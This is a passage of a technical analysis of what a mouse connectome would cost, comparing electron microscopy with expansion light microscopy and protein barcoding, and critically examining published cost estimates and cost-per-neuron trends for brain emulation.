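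More training data may help with this. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) collects 716,485 decisions by expert proofreaders, with more than 4.5 million images, from maps of mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue. The decisions cover splits and merges, and the team trained a single model on all of them. Brown and colleagues still call proofreading the step that limits the speed of the whole field. But with their dataset, the labour spent on earlier maps can make later ones cheaper, and researchers can compare rival methods on the same examples.

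### Labelling neurons with protein barcodes

E11 Bio tries to prevent the errors instead of correcting them. In its method, PRISM, each neuron makes its own random combination of protein tags, which software can read as a barcode anywhere along the cell. Two fibres that touch will therefore usually look different, even where the membrane between them is hard to see.

Park and colleagues, who include E11 Bio staff, built 18 tags, each a different short protein chain attached to green fluorescent protein, which spreads through the whole cell. They put the gene for each tag into a virus, mixed the viruses and injected 250 nanolitres into the hippocampus of year-old mice. Each neuron took up a random selection of the viruses. At least three weeks later, they cut the brains into slices 50 micrometres thick and swelled the slices fivefold in a gel. They then stained the tissue with antibodies that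 stick to particular tags, photographed it, stripped the antibodies off with hot detergent and stained it again for the next few tags. After 12 rounds of imaging, they had pictures of all 18 tags and of five proteins found at synapses.

The finished volume was about 0.01 cubic millimetres, which is one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. It contained 298 cell bodies, and only 146 of them (49%) carried any tag, so the rest had no barcode to help with tracing. To map every neuron, E11 Bio would have to combine the barcodes with a stain that shows all the cells, which Park and colleagues name as a next step.

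The barcodes improved the tracing of the labelled neurons. Correcting the test neurons took 690 edits when the software had the barcodes, compared with 1,466 when it had only a single colour, from the fluorescent protein common to all the tags. Run length, the distance the software follows a neuron before it makes a mistake, rose from 4.6% to 18% of the possible maximum.

In a second step, the software compared the barcodes of nearby fragments and joined those that matched. On a smaller test region, this raised the run length from 45% to 61% of the maximum and cut the measure of split errors from 0.144 to 0.057, but merge errors rose from 0.010 to 0.029. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the extra merges to collisions, where two neurons carry the same barcode.

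Park and colleagues report that the two steps together increase run length eightfold. The percentages above multiply to a gain of only about 5.4, so the eightfold figure probably comes from a different version of the measure or a different test region. Both gains are relative to a weak baseline, because a single fluorescent colour at a resolution of 35 × 35 × 80 nanometres is much harder to trace than a good electron microscope image. They are therefore not comparable to PATHFINDER's tenfold drop in errors, which is an improvement on the best earlier method for electron microscopy.

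Barcodes also help rejoin neurons across gaps, which may matter more for a whole brain. Software that follows a fibre from slice to slice loses it at a gap, but the fibre's barcode is the same on both sides. Park and colleagues found that each tag's brightness at the far end of a neuron closely tracked its brightness at the cell body. Their software rejoined neurons across small gaps in real tissue and, in simulations, across gaps of up to hundreds of micrometres. In a project that might lose thousands of slices, this would remove many of the splits that are hardest to repair by hand.

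### How many tags a mouse brain needs

With 18 tags, each present or absent, there are 2<sup>18</sup> = 262,144 possible combinations, as Payne notes. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so giving each one its own barcode would take at least 27 tags (134 million combinations), even if barcodes could be assigned one by one. The viruses deliver tags at random, so many neurons will share a barcode long before every combination has been used.

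If each tag appears in a share *p* of the neurons, independently of the others, the barcode of a neuron that carries *k* of the *n* tags has probability *q* = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>. The chance that none of the other *N* neurons has the same barcode is about e<sup>−*Nq*</sup>, and averaging this over all neurons gives the share with a unique barcode. The combinations are used most evenly when *p* is one half. In the experiment, each tag appeared in only 22% of the labelled cells on average, so barcodes with few tags recurred often. About 70% of the collisions involved cells with a single tag.

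For 18 tags at 22% and 5,000 neurons, the formula gives 55% unique barcodes. Park and colleagues' simulation, which used the measured distribution, gives 50%. The formula slightly overestimates uniqueness but is good enough to estimate larger numbers.

| Tags | Unique among 4,300 nearby fibres (tags in 22% of cells) | Unique in a whole mouse brain (tags in 22% of cells) | Unique in a whole mouse brain (tags in 50% of cells) |
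|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 58% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| 30 | 99% | 18% | 94% |
| 33 | over 99% | 34% | 99% |
| 47 | over 99% | 95% | over 99% |

Park and colleagues suggest that 30 tags could give every cell in a mouse brain its own barcode. According to the table, this is roughly right if each tag reaches about half of the neurons. At the 22% they have achieved so far, 30 tags would leave more than four-fifths of the neurons sharing a barcode with at least one other, and giving 95% of them a unique barcode would take 47 tags. Raising the share to 50% may be easier than finding 17 more tags that work. If the viruses infect neurons at random, it would take about 2.8 times as many copies of each virus per neuron. The viruses would also have to reach the whole brain evenly, whereas the injection in the experiment missed half the neurons in a much smaller area.

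However, tracing may not need barcodes that are unique across the whole brain, because the software mostly has to tell a fibre from its neighbours. It joined fragments only within about 10 micrometres of each other. A sphere of that radius contains about 4,300 excitatory synapses, so it should hold no more than a few thousand different axons. Eighteen tags would give 58% of these axons a unique barcode, and 30 tags would do so for 99% even at today's labelling (second column of the table). Thirty tags is a sensible target for a project that loses few slices. A project that expects to rejoin neurons across wide gaps, or between separately processed slabs, needs more tags because the software must distinguish between more fibres.

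Each added tag also costs money, because somebody has to stain and photograph the tissue for it. The experiment recorded 23 proteins in 12 rounds. At that pace, 30 tags plus the same five synaptic proteins would take about 18 rounds, and 47 tags plus those proteins about 27. E11 Bio's forecast of a hundredfold drop in the price of a mouse connectome depends on the barcodes and on swelling the tissue, which makes each round of imaging cheaper than electron microscopy. So far the barcodes have halved the number of edits at the segmentation stage, but only on labelled cells and against a weak baseline. This first result is promising but far short of the gain the forecast requires.

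### How accurate the map has to be

Nobody seems to have tested how accurate a wiring map must be for an emulation to work, though the answer could change the budget by billions of dollars. If *Autoproof*'s result carried over to the mouse, proofreading would cost a fifth of Wellcome's estimate, or $1.4 to $4.2 billion, for a project that settled for 90% of the correct merges. The last 10% would cost another $5.6 to $16.8 billion.

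Incomplete maps can still be useful. *Autoproof*'s 200,000 merges added only 1.3 percentage points to the completeness of the fly map, so most of the remaining loose fragments are probably small. Schons describes a 2024 model of the fly brain, built from the wiring map, that reproduced feeding and grooming well enough for researchers to check it against real flies. But the researchers had to silence most of the brain to do this, and a model that has to fly, court and learn may tolerate fewer gaps in the map.

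The amount of proofreading needed also depends on the purpose of the emulation. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals and represent a typical brain. Healthy mice differ in their wiring, so random errors smaller than those differences may do little harm to such a model. An emulation of one particular animal, with its memories, would need a much more accurate map. Merges are probably worse than splits in both cases, since a few merges between large neurons can link unrelated circuits.

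Modellers could test this on flies by adding splits and merges to the finished fly map at known rates and recording when the model's behaviour stops matching the animal's. Schons writes that a fly-sized model runs on consumer gaming hardware, so the test would cost little more than salaries. A fly result would not settle the question for mice, whose neurons have many more synapses, but it would give proofreaders a first idea of which errors they can safely leave uncorrected.

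## Expansion microscopy and the estimates of $10 million to $100 million

Several advocates of light microscopy estimate that a mouse connectome would cost $10 million to $100 million, compared with $8 to $22 billion in the Wellcome plan. Their estimates all rely on expansion microscopy, which works with cheap light microscopes. But imaging accounts for only $200 to $300 million of Wellcome's total, so nearly all of the difference has to come from proofreading.

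### How the swelling works

A light microscope cannot show two objects as separate if they are closer together than about 200 to 300 nanometres sideways, or about 1,000 nanometres in depth. Enlarging the tissue overcomes this limit. If the tissue swells 16-fold, two membranes 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart.

The best-tested recipe for mapping every neuron in a sample is LICONN, short for light-microscopy-based connectomics. A team from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Google developed it and described it in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025). The team pumps a fixative through the blood vessels of an anaesthetised mouse. The fixative contains formaldehyde, which locks proteins in place, and acrylamide, which gives the proteins chemical handles that will later bond to a gel.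 They leave the brain in fixative for another 8 to 12 hours, cut it into slices 50 micrometres thick, and soak the slices for three hours in two epoxides. One epoxide adds more handles, and the other ties the tissue's molecules together more firmly.

Next they soak the slices in the ingredients of a water-absorbing gel and let it set for two hours. The gel forms throughout the tissue and bonds to the handles. The tissue would still resist swelling, so they heat it in detergent at 95°C for 100 minutes, which breaks up its structure but leaves the proteins attached to the gel. In pure water, the gel then swells about fourfold in each direction.

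To swell the sample again, they first add a gel that does not expand, which stops the sample from shrinking back, and then a second absorbent gel that forms throughout the other two. Water then swells the sample to about 16 times its original width. After each gel sets, they neutralise its leftover reactive groups, because gels that bond to one another swell unevenly. Finally, they add a fluorescent dye that sticks to nearly all proteins, so cells and their contents look much as they do in an electron microscope. Collins and colleagues describe a related method, pan-ExM-t, that swells tissue 24-fold.

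A half-millilitre mouse brain would fill about two litres of gel after swelling 16-fold in each dimension, and almost seven litres after swelling 24-fold. The gel is mostly water, so light passes through it with little scattering. LICONN's lens can focus through 0.6 millimetres of gel, or 39 micrometres of the original tissue, before someone has to cut a layer away. A mouse brain 8 millimetres deep would need about 200 layers, compared with 200,000 slices for electron microscopy (EM).

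Light microscopes are also cheaper. Collins and colleagues price suitable ones at $104,000 to $300,000 each, and the multibeam electron microscope that scanned Google and Harvard's human sample at $4 million. But if each voxel covers 10 nanometres of the original tissue, both kinds of microscope must record the same number of voxels, so the saving depends on how many voxels a second each can record for its price.

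### What LICONN has achieved

Tavakoli and colleagues imaged a block of mouse cortex measuring 396 × 109 × 22 micrometres, or about 0.00095 cubic millimetres. They used a spinning-disk confocal microscope, a common laboratory instrument that scans a sample with about 300 points of light at once. The scan took 6.5 hours at 17 million voxels a second, including the time spent moving the sample. The resolution was about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 nanometres in depth.

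To test whether people could trace neurons in such images, the team used mice in which a few neurons make a fluorescent protein that shows their true path. Two people traced 37 stretches of axon, 880 micrometres in all, without seeing the fluorescence, and took one wrong turn. In a similar test on dendrites, the branches that receive signals, they found 259 of 289 spines, the small knobs where most excitatory synapses sit.

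The team then took a segmentation program built for EM, trained it on a block of hippocampus, and checked it against 99 fibres traced by hand. The software alone followed 92.8% of the traced paths correctly, leaving 31 splits and no merges between axons or dendrites. Proofreading the whole block raised the score to 95.6%, and nearly all the remaining errors involved spines. The team also trained a network to find excitatory synapses from the protein stain alone. It scored 0.92 on a scale where 1 means no missed and no false detections, so a large project might not have to stain those synapses separately.

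Light microscopes can also show particular proteins. The team used antibodies to tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones and to locate the channels that electrically connect astrocytes, a type of support cell. An emulation needs these details, and EM mostly misses them.

Tavakoli and colleagues describe the automated accuracy as comparable to the best EM results. The comparison is indirect because the EM scores and synapse counts come from studies of other tissue. The proofread block was also only 14 micrometres thick. It contained 18,268 pieces of axon with a combined length of 342 millimetres, or about 19 micrometres each on average. Software that follows a fibre correctly for 19 micrometres may still lose it over several millimetres.

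A single wrong turn in 880 micrometres is also too little data to estimate the error rate precisely. The rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 6 errors per millimetre. If the whole brain were as densely wired as the hippocampus block, it would contain about 2,000 kilometres of axon. At one error per millimetre, trained people tracing it would make about 2 billion errors, or roughly 30 per neuron. LICONN's images are good enough to trace, but nobody has shown that a large volume of them would be cheaper to proofread than EM images.

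### How fast light microscopes could scan a mouse brain

At LICONN's speed, one microscope would need about 390 years to scan 500 cubic millimetres, almost twice the 200 years that one of Princeton's transmission electron microscopes (TEMs) would need. Finishing in five years would take 78 confocal microscopes, which would cost $16 to $39 million at $200,000 to $500,000 each. The 40 TEMs needed to finish in the same time would cost $20 million. As demonstrated so far, expansion microscopy does not clearly save money on microscopes. But the LICONN team had not tried to optimise the speed, and other light microscopes are much faster.

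A light-sheet microscope illuminates a thin plane of the sample and photographs the whole plane at once. In a 2025 comparison in *Cell Reports Methods*, Collins and colleagues calculated how long such microscopes would take to scan a mouse brain, using the speeds of three published instruments and the volume of the swollen brain. They assumed 24-fold swelling for two of the instruments and 4.5-fold for the third, which they call VIPS. VIPS uses ultraviolet light to dissolve each layer of gel after scanning it. Nobody had used any of these microscopes at the assumed swelling to map a connectome.

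The table adds the number of microscopes needed for a five-year scan. For the TEMs it uses the corrected figure of 200 scope-years.

| Method | Scope-years per mouse brain | Price per microscope | Microscopes for a five-year scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam-deflection TEM | 200 | $500,000 | 40 ($20 million) |
| LICONN, spinning-disk confocal | 390 | $200,000–500,000 | 78 ($16–39 million) |
| ctASLM light sheet, 24-fold swelling | 230 | $120,000 | 46 ($5.5 million) |
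| SIFT light sheet, 24-fold swelling | 124 | $104,000 | 25 ($2.6 million) |
| VIPS light sheet, 4.5-fold swelling | 5 | $300,000 | 1 ($0.3 million) |

Collins and colleagues give 155 scope-years for SIFT because of an error in their supplement. They list the test sample as 5.5 × 4.6 × 3.5 millimetres but use 3.6 instead of 4.6 in the calculation. Their main text has the right speed, about 90 days per cubic millimetre of original tissue, which gives 124 scope-years.

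The VIPS row is far too optimistic. The comparison uses voxel size as a stand-in for resolution, and Collins and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their figures best cases. VIPS records voxels 56 nanometres wide, which correspond to 12 nanometres in the original tissue after 4.5-fold swelling. But however small its voxels, a light microscope has a physical resolution limit of 200 to 300 nanometres. That corresponds to 44 to 67 nanometres in the original tissue, two to three times coarser than LICONN. The microscope's developers scanned a mouse olfactory bulb at twofold swelling and could follow axons but not all dendrites and synapses.

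With LICONN's 16-fold swelling, the resolution would probably be good enough, but VIPS would have about 40 times as much gel to scan. At the published speed, one microscope would need about 195 years, so a five-year scan would take 39 microscopes ($12 million). If the microscope could use LICONN's coarser voxels and still record 700 million of them a second, one would need about nine years, and a five-year scan would take two ($0.6 million). Nobody has tested either case.

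SIFT and ctASLM are safer choices. Their voxels correspond to 18 nanometres of original tissue, so their resolution can't be much better than 35 nanometres, but it could be nearly the same in all three directions. If one of them worked on gels swollen 24-fold, the microscopes would cost about a tenth to a quarter as much as the TEMs. But swelling dims the sample by spreading the dye through thousands of times the volume, and a dimmer sample can need a longer exposure. Collins and colleagues assume that dense or amplified stains would make up for this.

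The fastest commonly discussed option is ExA-SPIM, a light-sheet microscope that the Allen Institute built to scan whole expanded brains. It can record up to 946 million voxels a second, about 56 times LICONN's rate, which would cut the time to scan a mouse brain from 390 scope-years to seven. Collins and colleagues give its working speed as 50 cubic centimetres a day. With the finest voxels they list, 1 × 1 × 2.5 micrometres, that is only about 230 million voxels a second, and a mouse brain would take 29 scope-years.

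The voxels are also much too large. With 24-fold swelling in each dimension, each voxel covers about 42 × 42 × 104 nanometres. Collins and colleagues consider this too coarse to map every neuron, so they leave ExA-SPIM out of their comparison. To match LICONN's 10 × 10 × 25 nanometres, the tissue would have to swell a hundredfold in each dimension, and a mouse brain would then fill 500 litres. Yet Payne, of E11 Bio, cites the ExA-SPIM paper when he claims that light microscopes can match the resolution and throughput of EM at a tenth of the cost.

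His claim makes more sense for a brain whose neurons carry protein barcodes, since software could then tell neighbouring fibres apart in coarser images. One ExA-SPIM microscope would scan a brain expanded 24-fold in about 140 days. Imaging 30 tags and five synaptic proteins would require 18 rounds of staining, or about seven scope-years, which is very little. But the resolution would be about 60 × 60 × 125 nanometres, nearly twice as coarse as in E11 Bio's own barcode experiment, where the software still needed many corrections. Collins and colleagues found no good measurements of how much resolution barcodes can replace. Running the tracing software on barcoded tissue at several resolutions would provide those measurements at little cost. Depending on the results, imaging could take seven scope-years or a thousand.

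The higher figure comes from combining barcodes with a scan of LICONN's quality. If the project scanned the protein stain once at full resolution and each of the 18 barcode rounds with voxels twice as wide in each dimension, each barcode round would need an eighth as many voxels as the protein scan. The total would be about 1,270 scope-years at LICONN's speed, more than three times the figure without barcodes.

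Electron microscopes are improving too. Harvard Gazette's *Want to speed brain research?* (2026) describes SmartEM, in which software guides a common single-beam scanning electron microscope to scan quickly and spend extra time only on important details. Researchers at Harvard and MIT expect it to work seven times faster. This would reduce the 5,700 scope-years for single-beam machines to about 800, still more than LICONN needs. But many universities already own such machines, so Aravinthan Samuel, a physicist on the team, sees SmartEM as a way to open the field to more laboratories.

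Collins and colleagues nevertheless call EM the most reliable near-term route to scanning a mouse brain. They expect either method to be feasible within about a decade if automated tracing works and, for light microscopy, if somebody develops a full production line for preparing and scanning the tissue. Their judgement of EM is notable because two of the three have ties to the other side. Todd Huffman appears in Payne's list of the E11 Bio team, and Randal Koene belongs to the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation. All three declare no competing interests.

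### What the low prices include

The lowest estimate comes from Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory at the Crick Institute in London worked with E11 Bio on its barcodes. In the title of a July 2023 blog post, he describes optical microscopy as a path to a $10 million mouse connectome "if it eliminates proofreading". Payne cites this figure as a possible marginal cost but considers tens of millions of dollars more likely.

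Payne also predicts that E11 Bio's method will reduce the cost of whole-brain connectomics at least a hundredfold. A hundredfold reduction would lower Wellcome's estimate from $8 to $22 billion to $80 to $220 million. The larger price is compatible with the smaller one because it covers much more.

Payne made another estimate with Adam Marblestone, a co-founder of Convergent Research, which set up E11 Bio. In an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, they put the price of a mouse connectome "nearer to $30 million". This is the average cost per brain in their proposal to map five small-mammal brains for $150 million, with $50 million for microscopes, robots and storage and $100 million for running costs. They call equipment a dominant expense, but it is only a third of their budget. If running costs were the same for each brain, the first would cost $70 million,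 including all the equipment, and each later one $20 million.

The two also understate the labour the conventional method would need. They write that it would take hundreds of person-years of proofreading, but Wellcome estimates 100,000. If barcodes saved only hundreds of person-years, they would hardly affect the budget.

Schons expects that recent advances could produce a complete mouse map in about five years for $100 million. He bases this on twentyfold tissue expansion, E11 Bio's barcodes and Google's neuron-tracing software, PATHFINDER. His guide to brain emulation puts the first mouse connectome at $200 to $300 million and later ones at $50 to $75 million. Five brains at those prices would average $80 to $120 million each, which may explain the $100 million figure. For a donor who wants only one brain, the $200 to $300 million estimate is the better guide.

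| Estimate | What it counts | What it assumes | Interest in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriques: $10 million | Probably one more brain on existing equipment | No proofreading | His laboratory worked on the barcodes |
| Payne: a hundredfold reduction, or about $80–220 million | A whole connectome, compared with Wellcome's total | Barcodes nearly eliminate proofreading, and imaging costs a tenth as much | Works at E11 Bio, which develops the method and seeks partners |
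| Payne: tens of millions | One more brain, without development or microscopes | The same | The same |
| Marblestone and Payne, for IFP: $30 million | Average of five brains, with equipment | E11 Bio's methods are ready to use at scale | Leaders of E11 Bio and its parent organisation, asking Congress for $150 million |
| Schons: $100 million | One mouse brain in about five years | Swelling, barcodes and PATHFINDER all work together | Advocate of brain emulation, but not a developer of the methods |

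Marblestone and Payne disclose their ties to E11 Bio. Those ties are no reason to dismiss their figures, since people who develop a method usually know its costs best. But four of the five rows come from people who worked on the same barcodes, so those estimates don't independently confirm one another.

Payne's tenfold saving would reduce imaging in Wellcome's budget to $20 to $30 million, and his 10- to 100-fold saving would reduce segmentation to $8 to $80 million. Together they would cost $28 to $110 million without any proofreading, so Schons's $100 million is reasonable only if proofreading is almost free. Marblestone and Payne's $30 million is near the bottom of that range. Rodriques's $10 million is at most half of Payne's figure for imaging alone, so it can only be a marginal cost.

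If people still have to proofread, doing so with PATHFINDER would add $260 to $780 million and bring Payne's figures to $290 to $890 million. EM with the same software would cost $500 million to $1.2 billion, so cheaper imaging would save about $250 million, or a quarter to a half of the EM total. To reduce the total much further, the barcodes would have to remove most of the proofreading.

How well barcodes and PATHFINDER would work together is also a guess. Google trained and tested PATHFINDER on EM images, so someone would have to retrain it for light images and adapt it to use the barcodes. It might work better with the extra information, but the savings could also overlap, since both methods may fix the same easy errors and leave the same hard ones.

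Storage would fit a low budget only if the project bought its own disks. A whole-brain scan with LICONN's voxels would take up about 205 petabytes at one byte per voxel. Collins and colleagues put the price of hard disks in 2023 at about $11 per terabyte, so the disks for one copy would cost $2.3 million, plus the cost of the machines and electricity to run them. Cloud storage at two cents per gigabyte per month would cost $4.1 million a month, which would use up a $10 million budget in less than three months, even with no other spending. Each barcode round would add more data.

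### From a speck of tissue to a whole brain

As of late 2026, light microscopes are much further from a whole mouse brain than electron microscopes are.

| Demonstration | Volume (mm³) | Share of a mouse brain |
|---|---|---|
| LICONN, fully proofread block of hippocampus | 0.00008 | 1/6,000,000 |
| LICONN, largest scan of cortex | 0.00095 | 1/530,000 |
| E11 Bio's barcoded hippocampus | 0.01 | 1/50,000 |
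| MICrONS, electron microscopy of cortex | 1 | 1/500 |

Every complete map of an animal's brain so far has been made with electron microscopes, including the second fruit fly map, which The New Indian Express reported in September 2026. A mouse brain is almost five orders of magnitude larger than the barcoded sample. Buying more microscopes would cover some of that difference, but several parts of the chemistry may fail in larger pieces of tissue.

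Uneven swelling is the most obvious problem. In four repeats of the LICONN recipe on tissue from three mice, the tissue swelled 15.4-fold on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Two neighbouring pieces, each a millimetre wide, could come out 14 and 17 millimetres wide. Software can easily rescale a whole piece, but it is harder to correct for one region stretching more than another within a piece. Long axons also have to be traced across many pieces. Tavakoli and colleagues found that the result also depended on the batch of sodium acrylate, the ingredient that makes the gel absorb water. These problems matter more to a project with only one brain than to a small laboratory, because the project can't replace a bad slice.

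Chemicals take longer to soak into thicker tissue. Tavakoli and colleagues usually worked with 50-micrometre slices. For 300-micrometre slices, they raised the epoxide concentration tenfold and softened the tissue for four hours instead of 100 minutes. The images looked as good as those from the thinner slices, but the published accuracy tests come from thinner slices. Diffusion time rises with the square of the thickness, so a whole mouse brain 8 millimetres thick would take about 700 times as long as a 300-micrometre slice. A project would almost certainly have to cut the brain first, into about 27 slabs of 300 micrometres or 160 slices of 50, and then match the fibres on either side of every cut.

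Cutting the gel after it swells is safer, since a cut destroys less of the enlarged tissue. Collins and colleagues wrote that nobody had a proper way to do this. Tavakoli and colleagues have since done it on a small scale. They scanned a layer of gel, shaved off most of it with a vibrating blade and scanned the next layer, so that each scan overlapped the one before. After 12 rounds they had a continuous volume 205 micrometres deep and could follow thin axons across the joins, but the area was only three by three fields of view. Imaging a whole brain in one piece would take 200 rounds on a soft block about 12 centimetres wide. Imaging it in slabs would take fewer rounds per slab but more handling.

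Staining may also vary across the brain. Tavakoli and colleagues photographed tissue from the hypothalamus, the cerebellum and the bundles of fibres that join the two hemispheres, but they measured tracing accuracy only in the cortex and hippocampus. Long axons run close together in these bundles, so one merge there could join neurons from opposite ends of the brain. Heat and detergent also destroy the sites that some antibodies attach to, so each protein modellers want to measure needs its own test.

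Neurons have to make the barcodes while they are alive, so nobody can repeat this step once the animal is dead. E11 Bio's viruses missed half the neurons near a single injection. If they missed even a tenth of the neurons in a whole brain, people or software would have to trace 7 million cells from the protein stain alone. At Wellcome's average of 2.9 hours and $100 to $300 per neuron, that would cost $700 million to $2.1 billion, or $26 to $78 million if PATHFINDER worked on them as well as its developers hope. Even the lower range exceeds the entire $10 million estimate and could use up most of the $100 million one.

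## Cost per neuron over time, and the extrapolation to a human brain

The estimates of $10 million to $100 million for a mouse connectome would be easier to believe if connectomes had been getting cheaper fast. Zanichelli and colleagues plot a curve in which the cost per neuron falls from about $16,000 in 1986 to a projected $1 or so by 2030, when a mouse connectome would cost $70 million and a human one $86 billion. But the historical part of the curve is based on only three animals, and the last hundredfold drop is a forecast.

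### The projects behind the curve

Zanichelli and colleagues calculated the cost per neuron in 2025 dollars for a worm, a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish, and added experts' estimates of current prices. The projections come from a budget template, which Schons says the team built to clarify the costs for itself.

The worm map of 1986 cost about $16,500 per neuron, or $5 million in total, and took about 15 years. The researchers tried to trace the neurons with a computer, but its 64 kilobytes of memory made it too weak, so they used coloured pens on printed photographs. They combined images from five animals, so the figure isn't strictly the cost of mapping one brain.

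The fly brain cost about $214 per neuron, or $30 million for 140,000 neurons. Schons puts the proofreading at about 33 person-years.

The zebrafish figure, about $100 per neuron, is the least certain of the three. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google has been recording a larval zebrafish's brain activity and mapping its wiring. Schons says such datasets have cost more than $10 million since 2019, which is about $100 for each of the fish's roughly 100,000 neurons. That money also paid for the recordings. The team was still proofreading the map when he wrote in 2026, so this figure, the lowest historical point on the curve, probably covers only the spending so far.

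Between the worm and the zebrafish, the cost per neuron fell 165-fold in 39 years, halving about every five years. To fall from $100 in 2025 to $1 in 2030, it would have to halve every nine months. At the old pace, it would reach $1 around 2060. The forecast is much steeper because it assumes that software or barcodes will remove nearly all the proofreading. The low estimates for a mouse make the same assumption, so the forecast is not independent evidence for them.

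The curve also changes species, and the animals' neurons differ greatly in size. Schons gives about $1,000 for a rodent neuron, ten times the zebrafish figure. A mouse neuron also costs more to map than a fly neuron, but a given volume of mouse brain costs less. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the mouse has 500 times as many neurons as the fly and 10,000 times the brain volume, so a mouse neuron takes up about 20 times as much tissue (about 7,100 cubic micrometres, compared with 355 for the fly). Mapping a cubic micrometre therefore cost about $0.60 in the fly and costs about $0.14 in the mouse. With the smaller fly brain volume that Collins and colleagues use, the fly figure would be about $1.70.

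The $1,000 figure is loosely defined. In Schons's guide it is the average price of a rodent neuron, but in his 2026 essay it covers only proofreading. The guide also assumes that a complex mouse neuron takes 50 hours of work at $50 an hour, or $2,500. The MICrONS project cost about $100 million and imaged 75,000 to 120,000 neurons, or $830 to $1,330 each. But proofreaders have finished only about 1,500 of them, which puts the cost at $67,000 per finished neuron, four times the worm's cost per neuron. This overstates the cost of reconstruction, because the budget also paid for recordings and new methods, but it is the closest match to the curve, which is based on finished neurons.

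With so few data points, the projected cost depends heavily on the choice of trend line. One option is to assume that cost per neuron depends on the size of the project instead of the year. From the worm to the fly, the number of neurons rose 467-fold and the cost of each fell 77-fold. If that relation continued, a mouse neuron would cost about $2.60, a whole mouse brain about $185 million, and a human connectome $1.5 billion. If the cost instead halved every five years from today's $1,000 for a rodent neuron, a mouse connectome would cost $1 billion around 2057. The data fit both lines equally well, and neither is a sound basis for a budget.

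Mapping an insect brain would test the cost curve for less money than mapping a mouse brain. Schons budgets $1 million for an expansion-microscopy connectome of an insect with up to a million neurons. He expects further fruit fly maps to cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars once software does the proofreading, or roughly $1 to $2 for each of a fly's 140,000 neurons. If no laboratory can produce a finished fly map for about that price by 2030, the curve is wrong for mice as well.

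### The thresholds as prices per neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues mark two budgets on their curve, $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. That is about $14 per neuron for the mouse and $1.16 for the human. The table converts the other estimates to cost per neuron in the same way.

| Estimate | Total | Per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, Wellcome plan | $8–22 billion | $114–314 |
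| Mouse, electron microscopy with PATHFINDER, without storage | $0.5–1.2 billion | $7–17 |
| **Mouse threshold** | **$1 billion** | **$14** |
| Mouse, first brain (Schons) | $200–300 million | $2.90–4.30 |
| Mouse, each later brain (Schons) | $50–75 million | $0.70–1.10 |
| Mouse, average of five (Marblestone and Payne) | $30 million | $0.43 |
| Mouse, Rodriques | $10 million | $0.14 |
| **Human threshold** | **$100 billion** | **$1.16** |
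| Human, at the price of a past megaproject | $10 billion | $0.12 |
| Human, at $1 billion | $1 billion | $0.012 |

The forecast of $1 per neuron is for a later mouse brain, whereas the worm, fly and zebrafish figures are for early projects that had to develop their methods as they went. A fair comparison would use the first mouse brain, at about $3 to $4 per neuron, which would still be a more than 200-fold drop from today's rodent price.

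The mouse threshold of $14 per neuron is demanding for electron microscopy. According to E11 Bio (2024), the Wellcome budget comes to about $4 per neuron for imaging, $11 for alignment and segmentation, and $100 to $300 for proofreading. The steps before proofreading come to about $15, so the original plan would exceed the threshold even if proofreading were free. With the cheaper segmentation now available, those steps come to about $5, which leaves $9 per neuron for proofreading, or about $600 million in total. That is near the upper end of the proofreading costs PATHFINDER might achieve.

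For the human brain, the result depends on the budget. The chart in Schons's essay marks human budgets of $1 billion and $10 billion instead of $100 billion, and he writes there that the price has to fall to $0.01 per neuron. In his guide he writes that $0.10 would bring a human connectome close to the cost of past megaprojects. The Human Genome Project, the particle physics laboratory CERN and the James Webb Space Telescope each cost around $10 billion. At $1 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $86 billion, which is within the $100 billion budget but 86 times the $1 billion one.

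### How earlier forecasts turned out

The 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom dealt more with technical requirements than with prices, and its most testable forecasts concern computers. It estimated that simulating a human brain with simple spiking neurons in real time would take 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, and expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2019. Frontier, in Tennessee, was the first to reach it on the standard benchmark, in 2022, which makes the forecast a good one by the standards of the field. The web edition of Zanichelli and colleagues' work now puts the requirement ten times higher, at about 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second.

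Computers arrived roughly on time, but the brain data needed to make use of them have come more slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the information neural recordings capture each second has grown about 100-fold since 2008. Even so, nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

Prices quoted in 2014 are closer to today's debate. *Rosetta Brains* (Marblestone, Daugharthy and colleagues, 2014) proposed mapping a mouse brain with light microscopes, without tracing any neurons. Each neuron would make its own random RNA sequence and send copies to its synapses. A microscope would then read the sequences on both sides of every synapse, one letter at a time, to identify the two cells that meet there.

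Marblestone and colleagues estimate that reading a mouse brain this way would cost $10 to $20 million, including the slicing equipment. Slices 100 nanometres thick would have a total area of 42,000 square centimetres. At the speed of commercial DNA sequencing machines, which also read letters by microscope, each square centimetre would take about eight hours, so one machine would need about 40 years. Finishing in three years would take about 13 machines at $1 million each.

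Two complications described in the same paper could push the price well above that range. The sequences on the two sides of a synapse are too close together for a light microscope to separate. Reading one side first and then the other solves this but doubles the imaging. The chemistry also misreads about 1% of letters, so a sequence of 30 letters comes out right only 74% of the time, and both sequences at a synapse only 55% of the time. Reading every letter three times would raise the accuracy for a single sequence to 99% but triple the imaging. Together, the two remedies would raise the imaging cost from $13 million to nearly $80 million. Marblestone and colleagues also suggested computational ways to avoid the extra passes, but those were untested too.

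In an accompanying cost analysis, the same group covered two other routes. They expected that imaging a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes could cost less than $100 million, with most of the remaining cost in tracing the neurons. The second route would have neurons swap DNA barcodes across their synapses, then extract the DNA and sequence it in bulk, without a microscope. That might map a whole mouse brain for $100,000 to $1 million.

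| Route in 2014 | Forecast for a mouse | Per neuron | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
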